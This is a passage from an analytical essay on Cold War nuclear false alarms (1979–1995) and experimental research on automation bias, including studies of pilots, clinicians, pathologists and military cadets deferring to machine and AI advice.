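The best-known story about these alarms comes from the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, who worked on the National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA. Gates heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were coming, then called back to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. He let his wife sleep, expecting everyone to be dead in half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

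Most of the evidence for when this happened fits 3 June 1980 better than 9 November 1979, the date given in the National Security Archive's 2012 collection and most retellings. But Gates's explanation, that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer, points to November.

The June alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. The November alarm came at mid-morning there, according to Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied both. The numbers also fit June, when SAC's screens went from 200 missiles to 2,020 within six minutes. In the notes that the National Security Archive published in 2020, Odom wrote of the conference on 3 June, "I monitored the call last night – eerie".

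Carter's reaction to the November alarm is further evidence. *National Security Policy*, a State Department volume of declassified documents, records his note on Brown's explanation: the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately". A week earlier, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had complained that, according to reports, no responsible official had heard about the alarm. *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* quotes his message alongside Odom. If Brzezinski had spent part of that night waiting to call the president, it would be odd for Carter to learn of the alarm from the defense secretary afterwards. Kimball gives the June date without comment.

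The June date is also hard to reconcile with the timing of the Pentagon's call. Senior people usually joined at the threat assessment level, but by the time the Pentagon raised the call to that level, every command post had concluded that the data were false. Odom would have had little reason to report an all-out attack at that point, so if June is correct, he must have heard about the missiles earlier or by another route.

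Brzezinski may also have mixed in memories of a third night. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon put Odom on a conference call about a single missile that a radar had reported off the Oregon coast. He told Brzezinski that the experience was "chilling" and made him wonder how to use the last four or five minutes (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022). In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom added that, under the rules, the duty officer should also have put Brzezinski and Brown on the call.

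Most likely, the call came on 3 June 1980 and Gates, or Brzezinski in telling him about it, mistakenly gave it the cause of the November alarm. The date affects how close the November alarm seems to have come to the president. According to the documents, that alarm reached only the officers who were evaluating it.

### The Oko satellites, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite signalled that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile. Four more warnings followed within minutes. The satellite was part of Oko, a system the Soviet Union had put into service the year before while it was still unreliable. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds when the satellite, the sun and the American missile fields lined up.

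Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellites' control centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. In later interviews he said that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that his staff could not see the missiles in the satellite's visual images. Soviet ground radars had not confirmed the launches either, but at first they could not have, because the missiles would still have been below their horizon. Petrov said he was never sure the alarm was false, and put the odds at about fifty-fifty.

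Stanislav Petrov had no authority to launch anything, although many accounts credit him with deciding not to. He was responsible for one warning channel, and his job was to tell his superiors whether to trust it. The satellite data also went to higher headquarters automatically. A launch would have required the General Staff to accept the warning and the political leadership to give an order, and there would have been several minutes for radar data to contradict the warning.

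Petrov's report was still important. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and relations with Washington were the worst they had been in twenty years. If Petrov had reported the attack as real, the General Staff would have had a computer warning confirmed by a trained officer, and a few minutes to wait for the radars. No one knows how it would have used those minutes. People who claim that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war are assuming that every later check would have failed.

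Petrov's case differs from the American ones because he had very little evidence against the alarm. In 1980, American officers had working sensors that should have detected the missiles but had not. Petrov relied mostly on an argument about how an enemy would behave, and it was not conclusive, since a small first strike to disrupt Soviet command was conceivable.

### The Norwegian research rocket, 1995

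On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar detected a large rocket rising off the coast of Norway. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, but the early part of its flight looked like that of a missile from an American submarine. A single missile would have been a strange attack, but it could have been meant to explode at high altitude and blind Russia's radars before the main strike. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

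The warning went up the chain of command and activated the briefcase that the Russian president would use to confer with his commanders and authorise a launch. Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. The crews kept tracking the rocket and saw that it was heading away from Russia. It came down in the sea near Spitsbergen.

Bruce Blair and two colleagues wrote in 1997 that senior Russian officers took about eight minutes to conclude that the rocket was harmless, leaving them only a few minutes before their deadline for responding to an attack. If their account is right, Russia came closer to a launch decision than the United States did in any of its false alarms.

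Sceptics answer that the dramatic account of the incident relies heavily on Yeltsin's word. He was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reason to show that he was in command. Activating the briefcase opens a line of communication, which is far short of considering a launch, and there is no public evidence that Russian nuclear forces raised their readiness. The sceptics have the stronger argument about Yeltsin's intentions. But a warning that reaches a head of state within minutes is serious even if he never considers firing, because it has passed every check below him.

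### Did the checks work, or was it luck?

After each American alarm, officials concluded that people had caught the machine's mistake. Brown told Carter in November 1979 that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". After the June alarms, he trusted the computers less and called the situation very serious, but he still trusted the people. Hart and Goldwater thought the system as a whole had worked. Brown went further in a memorandum quoted by Time, assuring Carter that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer data.

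Sagan disagreed in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In the National Security Archive's summary, he treated the alarms as "normal accidents", failures that a complicated system will occasionally produce however careful its operators are. They had ended well partly because of the circumstances. If Soviet missile tests had coincided with the false data, or if the two countries had been in a crisis, officers might have launched bombers or done something worse. By blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape, officials avoided asking whether they had designed the command system badly, and persuaded themselves that it was foolproof.

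The fact that every past false alarm ended safely is also limited evidence of how good the checks were. If one had led to a nuclear war, there would probably be no historians left to record it, so anyone looking back will find only alarms that ended safely, whether the checks were excellent or merely adequate.

Even without that problem, five alarms are too few to prove much. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of getting past every check, all five would still end safely 59% of the time. At the 95% confidence level, five safe outcomes out of five rule out only failure rates above 45%. NORAD evaluated a much larger sample of roughly one thousand possible threats between 1977 and 1983, but officers dismissed nearly all of them at the first check, so they provide little evidence about the later checks.

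A more useful comparison is how many checks were left when each alarm stopped. Many were left in November 1979 and June 1980. Several working sensors contradicted the screens, officers at different command posts independently reached the same conclusion, and nobody had asked the president for anything. Luck played a small part in those outcomes. Petrov's alarm had fewer checks left, including his own judgment. By his own account, his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to follow orders, and another officer on that shift might have reported an attack.

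The June 1980 false alarm allows a limited test of Sagan's examples. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* also credits low tension for the scepticism of November 1979, and notes that relations deteriorated within months when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Officers still rejected the data within minutes in June 1980, after the invasion, so bad relations alone were not enough to make them believe it. They might have believed it during a crisis in which forces were already moving.

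NORAD evaluated 69 possible threats in the first half of 1980, or one for every 127 half-hours, so the chance that a real detection of that kind would begin during a half-hour false alarm was a little under 1%. If a crisis made such detections ten times as frequent, the chance would be nearly 8%. One of the 69 was the launch of four Soviet submarine missiles on 15 March, less than three months before the chip failed. If the two events had overlapped, the officers could no longer have said that the sensors showed nothing.

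Sagan seems most clearly right about how poorly the organisations learned. In March 1980 Hartinger wrote that stringent safeguards would prevent a repetition of the November alarm. They may have done so, but eleven weeks later a different fault caused a similar false alarm. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, called Brown's explanation of the November alarm "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball" from which nobody could work out what had happened. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, was disturbed by the complacency he saw about false alerts. After the June alarms Odom argued in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* that the Joint Chiefs and SAC could not be left to investigate alone, and that the president needed an outside commission.

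The military did learn from these alarms. Fighters took off in November 1979 but not in June 1980, and SAC later tightened its duty officer's instructions. But these changes fixed only the faults that had just been exposed. Brown warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert. That warning was sounder than his assurance that there was "no chance" of anything irretrievable. The record suggests that alarms like those of 1979 and 1980 pose a low risk in peacetime, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero, and it includes no false alarm of that size during a nuclear crisis.

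### Why people disbelieved the machine

The people in these cases showed little automation bias. In November 1979 and June 1980, the officers with access to the sensors doubted the computer's warning almost at once because it didn't match a second source. In June, what the computer displayed was also absurd. Petrov disbelieved his satellites because an attack with five missiles made no sense to him, and Slemon, if the story is true, doubted his warning because of where Khrushchev was. The Norwegian rocket was an exception, because the Russian crews had no reason to disbelieve their radar. It was tracking a real object, and more data from the same radar showed that the object was not a threat.

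Brzezinski, who had no screen, was probably the person who believed most firmly in an attack. If Gates's account is roughly right, he heard the number of missiles over the telephone before he heard why the duty officers were suspicious, which was that the sensors had detected nothing and the figures were jumbled. He rightly asked for confirmation before calling Carter.

A false attack is also harder to recognize when it looks realistic. Random 2s are easy to dismiss, but Brown admitted that NORAD's staff could not tell from the display alone that the November attack was simulated and needed data from the satellites and radars.

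## Why people defer to a machine's output

The American officers who rejected the false attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 had working sensors to compare with their screens, and in 1980 the screens showed nonsense. Psychologists have studied a harder situation, in which the machine is usually right, its errors look normal, and people see the evidence against them only if they check. In experiments with students, airline pilots and doctors, many people did not check, or checked and followed the machine anyway.

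### Errors of omission and commission

People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not alert them to it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong alert or instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Launching in response to a false alarm would involve a commission error. Omission errors matter most when a machine acts unless a person intervenes, because a machine that has picked the wrong target will not usually raise an alarm about it.

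Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment on both errors in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the full design. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers told this group that the aid could miss events and give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right.

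| Type of event | Number | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gives the right prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gives no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gives a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" is what remains after subtracting the other rows from the total.)

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of them. (Skitka writes that the aided group caught 65%, but her averages give 59%, which Parasuraman and Manzey use in their 2010 review.) Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

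The aid still improved the total score. Students who used it gave about eleven more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve events where it failed. That is a net benefit if all mistakes are equally serious, but the students were better off without the aid if a mistake on one of those twelve events is more than about 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary one. In missile warning, a single commission error could do more harm than any number of ordinary successes could outweigh, so an improvement in average accuracy is a poor guide to whether an aid makes a mistaken launch less likely.

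Professional pilots made the same errors. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested 25 airline pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have computer displays in place of most dials. The pilots missed about 55% of the automation failures that the simulator did not announce. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire warning shut the engine down, although the other engine instruments showed normal readings.

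Many of the pilots also recalled seeing other signs of a fire that the simulator had never shown. An officer who honestly reports that he checked a warning against other indicators may likewise be remembering what he expected to see, so another command post would do better to ask him for the sensor reading than for his conclusion.

Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating supposedly suggested by a new AI system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. Because every mammogram came with a suggestion, the gap combines the benefit of right suggestions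 with the harm of wrong ones. Even so, ten correct suggestions were apparently enough for many specialists to give up their own judgement.

*Black Box Warning*, a 2023 paper on language models in medicine, cites a study of real patients in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. One patient in ten received unnecessary drugs as a result.

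### Counting deference

Other experiments have found much lower rates. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task, this time seeing an AI program's estimates. The researchers counted automation bias when an expert first put an image on the correct side of a 25% threshold used in genetic testing, then moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong estimate from the program. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%.

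That figure looks far lower than Skitka's 65% because the two measure different things. Skitka divided the errors by the number of times the aid was wrong, while Rosbach and colleagues divided them by all assessments, including those where the program was right. If Skitka's errors are divided by all events, the aid caused about six per 100, almost the same rate as in Rosbach's study. People can be very likely to follow a machine when it is wrong, even if such errors make up a small share of all their assessments.

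The experts' average error fell when they had the program's estimates. But when experts switched to the program's side of the threshold, they corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38. Some of those 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the program, because experts who estimate the same image twice often give different answers, and no group in this experiment repeated the task without AI.

### Why people stop checking

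The oldest explanation is that people use the machine's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. A pilot who would normally read four instruments reads one message and treats it as a summary of the rest. Skitka tested this against the alternative that people see the contrary evidence but give it too little weight.

Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying an airliner with two engines. A computer reported that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing, and the students had to choose which engine to turn off. They made this choice 18 times as she varied how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), their average was 0.01. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable. Students in similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant showed no overall preference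 for the computer either.

So people who made commission errors in the flight task had probably not looked at the gauges. But students reading a scenario have no other task, and the evidence is in the text. Parasuraman and Manzey describe experiments in which some participants called up all the information needed to show that a diagnosis was wrong and accepted it anyway. Some may have discounted what they saw, and others may have looked at a number without taking it in.

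In the power-plant scenario, students also tended to follow whichever source indicated that a shutdown was needed, whether it was the computer (an average of 0.36) or the gauges (−0.38). The tendency was stronger when failing to shut down might release radioactivity. Skitka calls this a bias towards action. It could equally be good sense, since an unnecessary shutdown loses some electricity while a missed one could harm thousands of people. A missile warning also indicates a need to act, but a mistaken launch would be at least as terrible as a failure to respond, so we can't infer from the students' caution about reactors what they would do with missiles.

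Parasuraman and Manzey argue that people with several tasks give less attention to the one the machine seems to be handling. If they skip a check and nothing goes wrong, which is the usual result when the machine is reliable, they learn that they can skip the next one. This can happen without anyone deciding to trust the machine completely. The students in Skitka's flight task followed their aid's wrong instructions even though they underrated it, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

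Students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors. Skitka reverses this in her summary, but the correlations in her results are clear. The cause could run in either direction, because students who checked more often would also have noticed more failures.

Lyell and Coiera, who reviewed this research in 2017, put more emphasis on how hard an output is to verify. Competing tasks cannot be the whole explanation, because people also defer to machines when they have only one task. A gauge can be checked at a glance, but checking whether a drug is safe for a patient may require holding several conditions, doses and other prescriptions in memory while comparing them. People are more tempted to accept an answer when it is harder to check. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both types of error among people using prescribing software, but neither interruptions nor more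 complicated prescribing tasks made these errors more common. That result counts against the simple theory that people defer because they are busy, and it is also hard to reconcile with any theory that harder tasks produce more deference.

The missile counts of 1980 were fairly easy to check against the direct satellite feed. A score combining satellite, radar and intelligence data would be much harder to check, because even an officer who could see every reading would have to work out how the program had weighed them.

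People may also defer because responsibility feels shared. In Skitka's experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, as did those who thought it made them more accurate (correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.66). Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but telling pilots they would be held accountable had no significant effect. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

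Adding a second person did not significantly reduce either type of error when Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, even though both members of each pair were told to monitor the instruments. People often make less effort in a group, which may be one reason. The second student also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, so the experiment did not test a colleague whose only job was to check. But the results suggest that two officers watching the same display shouldn't count as two independent checks.

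### Why a more reliable machine can be harder to supervise

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had participants fly a simulator by hand and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines for faults. Participants were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. For some participants, the system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. Participants caught about 33% of the missed faults when reliability was constant and 82% when it changed. When monitoring was their only task, participants in both groups caught nearly all of them.

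Automation bias seems to be stronger when a machine's reliability is steady than when it changes. Lyell and Coiera report that people made more errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote this finding and infer, as many writers do, that higher accuracy increases the bias. But the experiment mainly compared steady with changing reliability, and some participants with steady reliability had a consistently poor system. Changing performance seems to have kept people alert by reminding them that the machine could fail.

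Still, there is a good reason to expect accuracy to matter. The more accurate the machine, the fewer failures its users see, and the less often a check repays the effort. Whether this outweighs the benefit of having fewer errors is a matter of arithmetic:

errors that get through = machine's error rate × chance that the person misses each error

Suppose a machine errs in 10% of cases and its users miss 18% of the errors. Then 1.8% of cases end in an uncaught error. Now suppose engineers halve the machine's error rate to 5%, but the users become complacent and miss 67%. The rate of uncaught errors rises to about 3.4%. If the engineers instead cut the error rate to 1%, it falls to about 0.7%, although each remaining error is much more likely to get through. (The machine error rates are invented, and the miss rates come from the 1993 experiment, which did not compare machines of these accuracies.)

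Making a machine much more reliable usually improves safety, but the person supervising it becomes a weaker safeguard. A planner who multiplies the machine's new, lower error rate by the old rate at which people missed its errors will overestimate how safe the machine and supervisor are together. Scharre worried that people would stop looking for errors in warning systems that perform well throughout peacetime. This would do most harm if a system's error rate then jumped in a crisis.

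### When false alarms teach people to ignore warnings

Frequent false alarms make people less likely to defer to a machine. In experiments by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true, so they ignored many alarms from an unreliable system. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. With the sensor from the earlier example, whose alarms are real 1% of the time, an officer who dismissed every alarm would be right 99% of the time but would miss any real attack.

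People learn separately from a machine's alarms and its silences, so the cry-wolf effect and the reliability paradox can both hold even though they seem to contradict each other. Joachim Meyer, an engineering psychologist, distinguishes compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, assuming all is well when no alarm sounds. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, while missed events reduce reliance if people find out about them. An officer can therefore be too sceptical of a sensor's alarms and too trusting of its silence at the same time.

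Failures also change people's behaviour more than successes do. One memorable false alarm can undo the trust built over a long period of good service, which may be why Petrov readily distrusted a new and troublesome satellite system. But what people learn from one fault may not help them with another. American officers saw thousands of harmless detections a year around 1980 and learned to recognise falling rocket bodies and test launches. This would have given them little practice with a simulated mass attack on a live display, which looked nothing like the routine false alarms.

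### Whether time pressure makes people more trusting

Experiments conflict on whether people defer more to machines under time pressure, though military writers often assume they do. Rice and colleagues (2008) found that people depended more on an automated aid when time was short. Rieger and Manzey (2022) had people search luggage X-rays for weapons, with either 9 or 4.5 seconds per bag. According to Rosbach and colleagues' summary, people relied on the automated aid less when they had less time.

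Part of the difficulty is that time pressure can increase deference in two ways. Suppose a person has a chance *c* of checking a wrong alert, always follows it if he doesn't check, and has a chance *d* of following it even after seeing contrary evidence. Then:

chance of following a wrong alert = (1 − *c*) + *c* × *d*

With invented values of 80% for *c* and 10% for *d*, he follows 28% of wrong alerts. If a deadline cuts *c* to 30%, he follows 73%, even though he trusts the machine no more than before. If he has plenty of time but becomes more trusting, so that *d* rises to 30%, he follows 44%. Researchers who record only how often people follow the machine cannot tell these cases apart. More time or a faster check would help someone facing a deadline, but would do much less for someone who sees the contrary evidence and dismisses it.

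In Rosbach and colleagues' recent pathology experiment, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half the images. Automation bias occurred in 19 of 280 cases both with and without the countdown. When it occurred, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes the bias more severe. But each group had only 19 cases of bias, and the errors varied widely within both, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

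The better evidence concerns how far the experts moved towards the program's estimate. Researchers measure this by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (machine's estimate − first estimate)

An expert who first says 20%, sees the program's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of this measure that always falls between 0 and 1. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase.

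People can give a machine more weight without becoming more biased. The countdown raised the experts' average error when they worked alone from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points, and it had no effect on the program. An expert who knows his own estimate has become less reliable should rely more on advice that hasn't. A standard rule for combining two independent estimates weights each by the inverse of its squared error. If 0.48 was the right weight for the program without the countdown, the rule gives 0.54 with it, the same weight the experts gave. The match is this close partly by luck, since both figures are uncertain and the program's errors may not have been independent of the experts'. But the experts at least increased the weight by no more than a sensible person would have.

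The experiments give good reason to think that people check less when they have no time to check, but little reason to think that haste makes them more trusting. The important question for a warning officer is therefore whether a check fits into the time available. Ten seconds is too short for a telephone call to a radar site, but three minutes may be enough if the line is already open. An officer who has a quick check might do as well in three minutes as in ten, while an officer without one might defer to the display either way.

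Experience offers some protection against deferring to a machine. Pathologists with more years in the field gave the program's estimates less weight, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. But pathologists who felt more confident while using the program gave its estimates more weight, and seeing the estimates generally raised their confidence. A commander therefore can't treat an officer's confidence in a machine-assisted judgement as evidence that the officer reached it independently.

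### Fluent errors from language models

A language model, a program that generates text from patterns learned in a large body of writing, can make errors that are harder to notice than a wrong number on a gauge, because it may state something false as confidently as something true. *Black Box Warning* predicted in 2023 that doctors would overlook such errors and act on them, treating patients too early or not at all.

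There is now some evidence that doctors follow wrong advice from language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. The trial does not show that fluent language caused the bias, because doctors also follow wrong advice from much simpler programs. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the effect of fluency plausible but found no study that tested it directly. A direct test would give doctors the same wrong diagnosis either as a bare label or as a well-written explanation, and compare how often they accepted it in each case.

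Even if fluency has no persuasive power of its own, it removes a clue that people have used to spot errors. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors tend to be plausible but false. In June 1980, a faulty chip produced missile counts so absurd and contradictory that they exposed the fault. A language model summarising the same data might have left out the contradictions, or supplied a reason for them, and given an officer a coherent account of an attack. The officer would then have had to check each claim against the sensor data, which is much more work than noticing that a number makes no sense.

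## Experiments on deference in military and nuclear decisions

Until recently, almost no experiments on automation bias involved weapons. In several newer ones, people identify military aircraft, choose targets or decide whether to launch a nuclear strike, with advice from a machine that is sometimes wrong. They defer to the machine at rates from about 4% to 67%, but much of that range comes from how the researchers counted deference.

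### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Earlier research, such as Mary Cummings's 2004 paper on time-critical decision aids, had mostly dealt with aviation or older automation, or used small samples, and Horowitz and Kahn wanted to go beyond it.

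Respondents looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They practised five times with feedback and no time limit. They then did ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft. After most answers an adviser gave an opinion, and respondents could change their answer. The survey presented the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

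Respondents changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. If the advice was right at random half the time, it differed from a respondent's initial answer in half of those rounds, regardless of the respondent's skill. Respondents therefore switched to the advice in at most 46% of disagreements. They followed a fully trained human slightly more often than a fully tested algorithm, but followed the algorithm more often when both were still in training.

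Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on how deference varied with people's background in AI, which they scored from 0 to 1 by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their model, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with no background, rose to a peak of 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% at the top of the scale. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

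The drop at the highest scores is less certain than it looks. The 16% seems to be the model's value for a perfect score of 1, but the highest score anyone got was 0.86. At that score, the published coefficients give about 19%, roughly the same as for people with no background. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions fully correctly, so the survey provides little evidence about experts.

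Switching is also a poor measure of automation bias, because it includes people who changed a wrong answer to a right one. The average respondent got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser said to have passed extensive tests. Respondents who got every practice round right switched after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

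Switching was about three percentage points more common in the harder rounds. This doesn't settle whether time pressure increases deference, because the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison included only advice from an AI and only the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the answer against the picture.

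| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated rate of such switches when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the rounds counted, including the roughly half in which the AI was right and nobody could make this error. The 8.3% and 18.2% come from a statistical model that used only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI, and attitudes towards it. They are about twice as high mainly because they leave out the rounds with right advice. The higher pair is the better measure of how well a person guards against a machine's mistakes.

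Even those figures probably understate how readily people gave up a correct answer, because they include people who had already misidentified the aircraft and whose mistake the AI then repeated. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, and the public got 52%. If each group was as accurate in the rounds counted as in practice, cadets abandoned about a tenth of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and the public abandoned about a third.

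The last row of the table shows what Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, which they conclude was equally common in both groups and much more common than automation bias. But their definition seems to include people who had nothing to correct. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, learned that the AI had given the same answer and kept his own would count as having rejected correct advice. Since the AI was right in only about half the rounds, the highest possible score was around 50%, and both groups came close to it. The 45% is therefore not evidence that either group distrusted good advice, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. A better measure would be how often people refused the correction in rounds where they were wrong and the AI was right.

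The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is better supported, although it is based on only 20 errors. The 95% confidence intervals, 4% to 12% for cadets and 15% to 21% for the public, do not overlap.

Why the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI helped, and the cadets did know much more about AI. But in their model, neither background in AI, attitudes to AI, nor practice scores predicted errors. The best evidence that cadets were more discerning is that they switched nearly twice as often for a fully tested adviser as for one still in training (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public switched at almost the same rate for both (11.7% against 11.4%). Other tables in the paper give switching rates about twice as high, so these ratios are more reliable than the rates themselves.

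The groups also differed in ways unrelated to military training. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become far more common. The public came from nine countries, and 57% were women, compared with 28% of the cadets. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did earned a little course credit. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because the aircraft task had not changed and most people still knew little about AI. That's plausible, but since every cadet answered in 2025, nobody can separate the effect of being a cadet from the effect of the date.

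The design also left out errors of omission. Respondents could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment did not test what they would do if a machine failed to warn them.

In 2023 Horowitz and Kahn defended surveying the public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. The cadets' results are a reason to expect a difference, and they suggest that surveys of the public may overstate how often trained people would follow a wrong identification.

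### Advice on whether to kill

People deferred much more in the experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). These put 135 people in a university laboratory and 423 online through a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked as containing enemies and four as containing civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, which was random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile, with no time limit on these decisions.

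When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the laboratory and 67% online. Accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory, and from 65% to 41% online, which is worse than guessing. Most participants also changed their decision about whether to fire, even though the robot had introduced itself as fallible and the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

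Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people are strongly inclined to overtrust unreliable AI. But participants had little chance of finding out that this robot was useless, because nobody told them which answers were right. How often it agreed with them was only a weak clue. A person who is right 72% of the time would agree about eight times in twelve with a robot that is right 90% of the time and errs independently, and six times in twelve with one that answers at random. Few people would notice that difference over twelve rounds.

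Participants also deferred to the robot mostly when they were unsure. Those who reversed their answers had started with an average confidence of about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who held firm. In the online experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Switching made sense given those beliefs, but it was a mistake to rate an untested robot so highly. In the laboratory, participants followed the robot's advice without becoming more confident that it was right.

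The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants reversed 68% of their identifications for a humanoid robot and 65% for a machine that only displayed text. The stakes seem to have mattered more, because participants were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy, which meant killing, than from enemy to civilian, which meant holding fire. A warning officer may not show the same caution, since he may believe that failing to respond to a real attack would also lead to many deaths.

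These experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they can't show whether people would have deferred less to another person. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with 62 US military cadets. For three months the cadets worked in a command-and-control simulation with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and check targets. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21. Each cadet then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from saving all the civilians, which meant more deaths in total, to saving all the soldiers.

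When the assistant advised minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human one. Those shares are almost identical, but the groups were so small that the true difference could be up to about 25 percentage points in either direction. The assistant then advised the opposite, protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again.

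The dilemma had no correct answer, so none of these changes was an error. Some cadets may also have felt that each new message called for a new response, and no group answered again without advice. Still, in both this experiment and the aircraft surveys, people treated advice from machines and humans much alike. Cadets at West Point switched after 6.5% of the AI's recommendations and 6.1% of the human analyst's, an insignificant difference. This suggests that replacing the machine with a human adviser would not remove the problem, since an officer who telephones a false assessment to a colleague may be just as persuasive as a screen.

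### A simulated decision to launch

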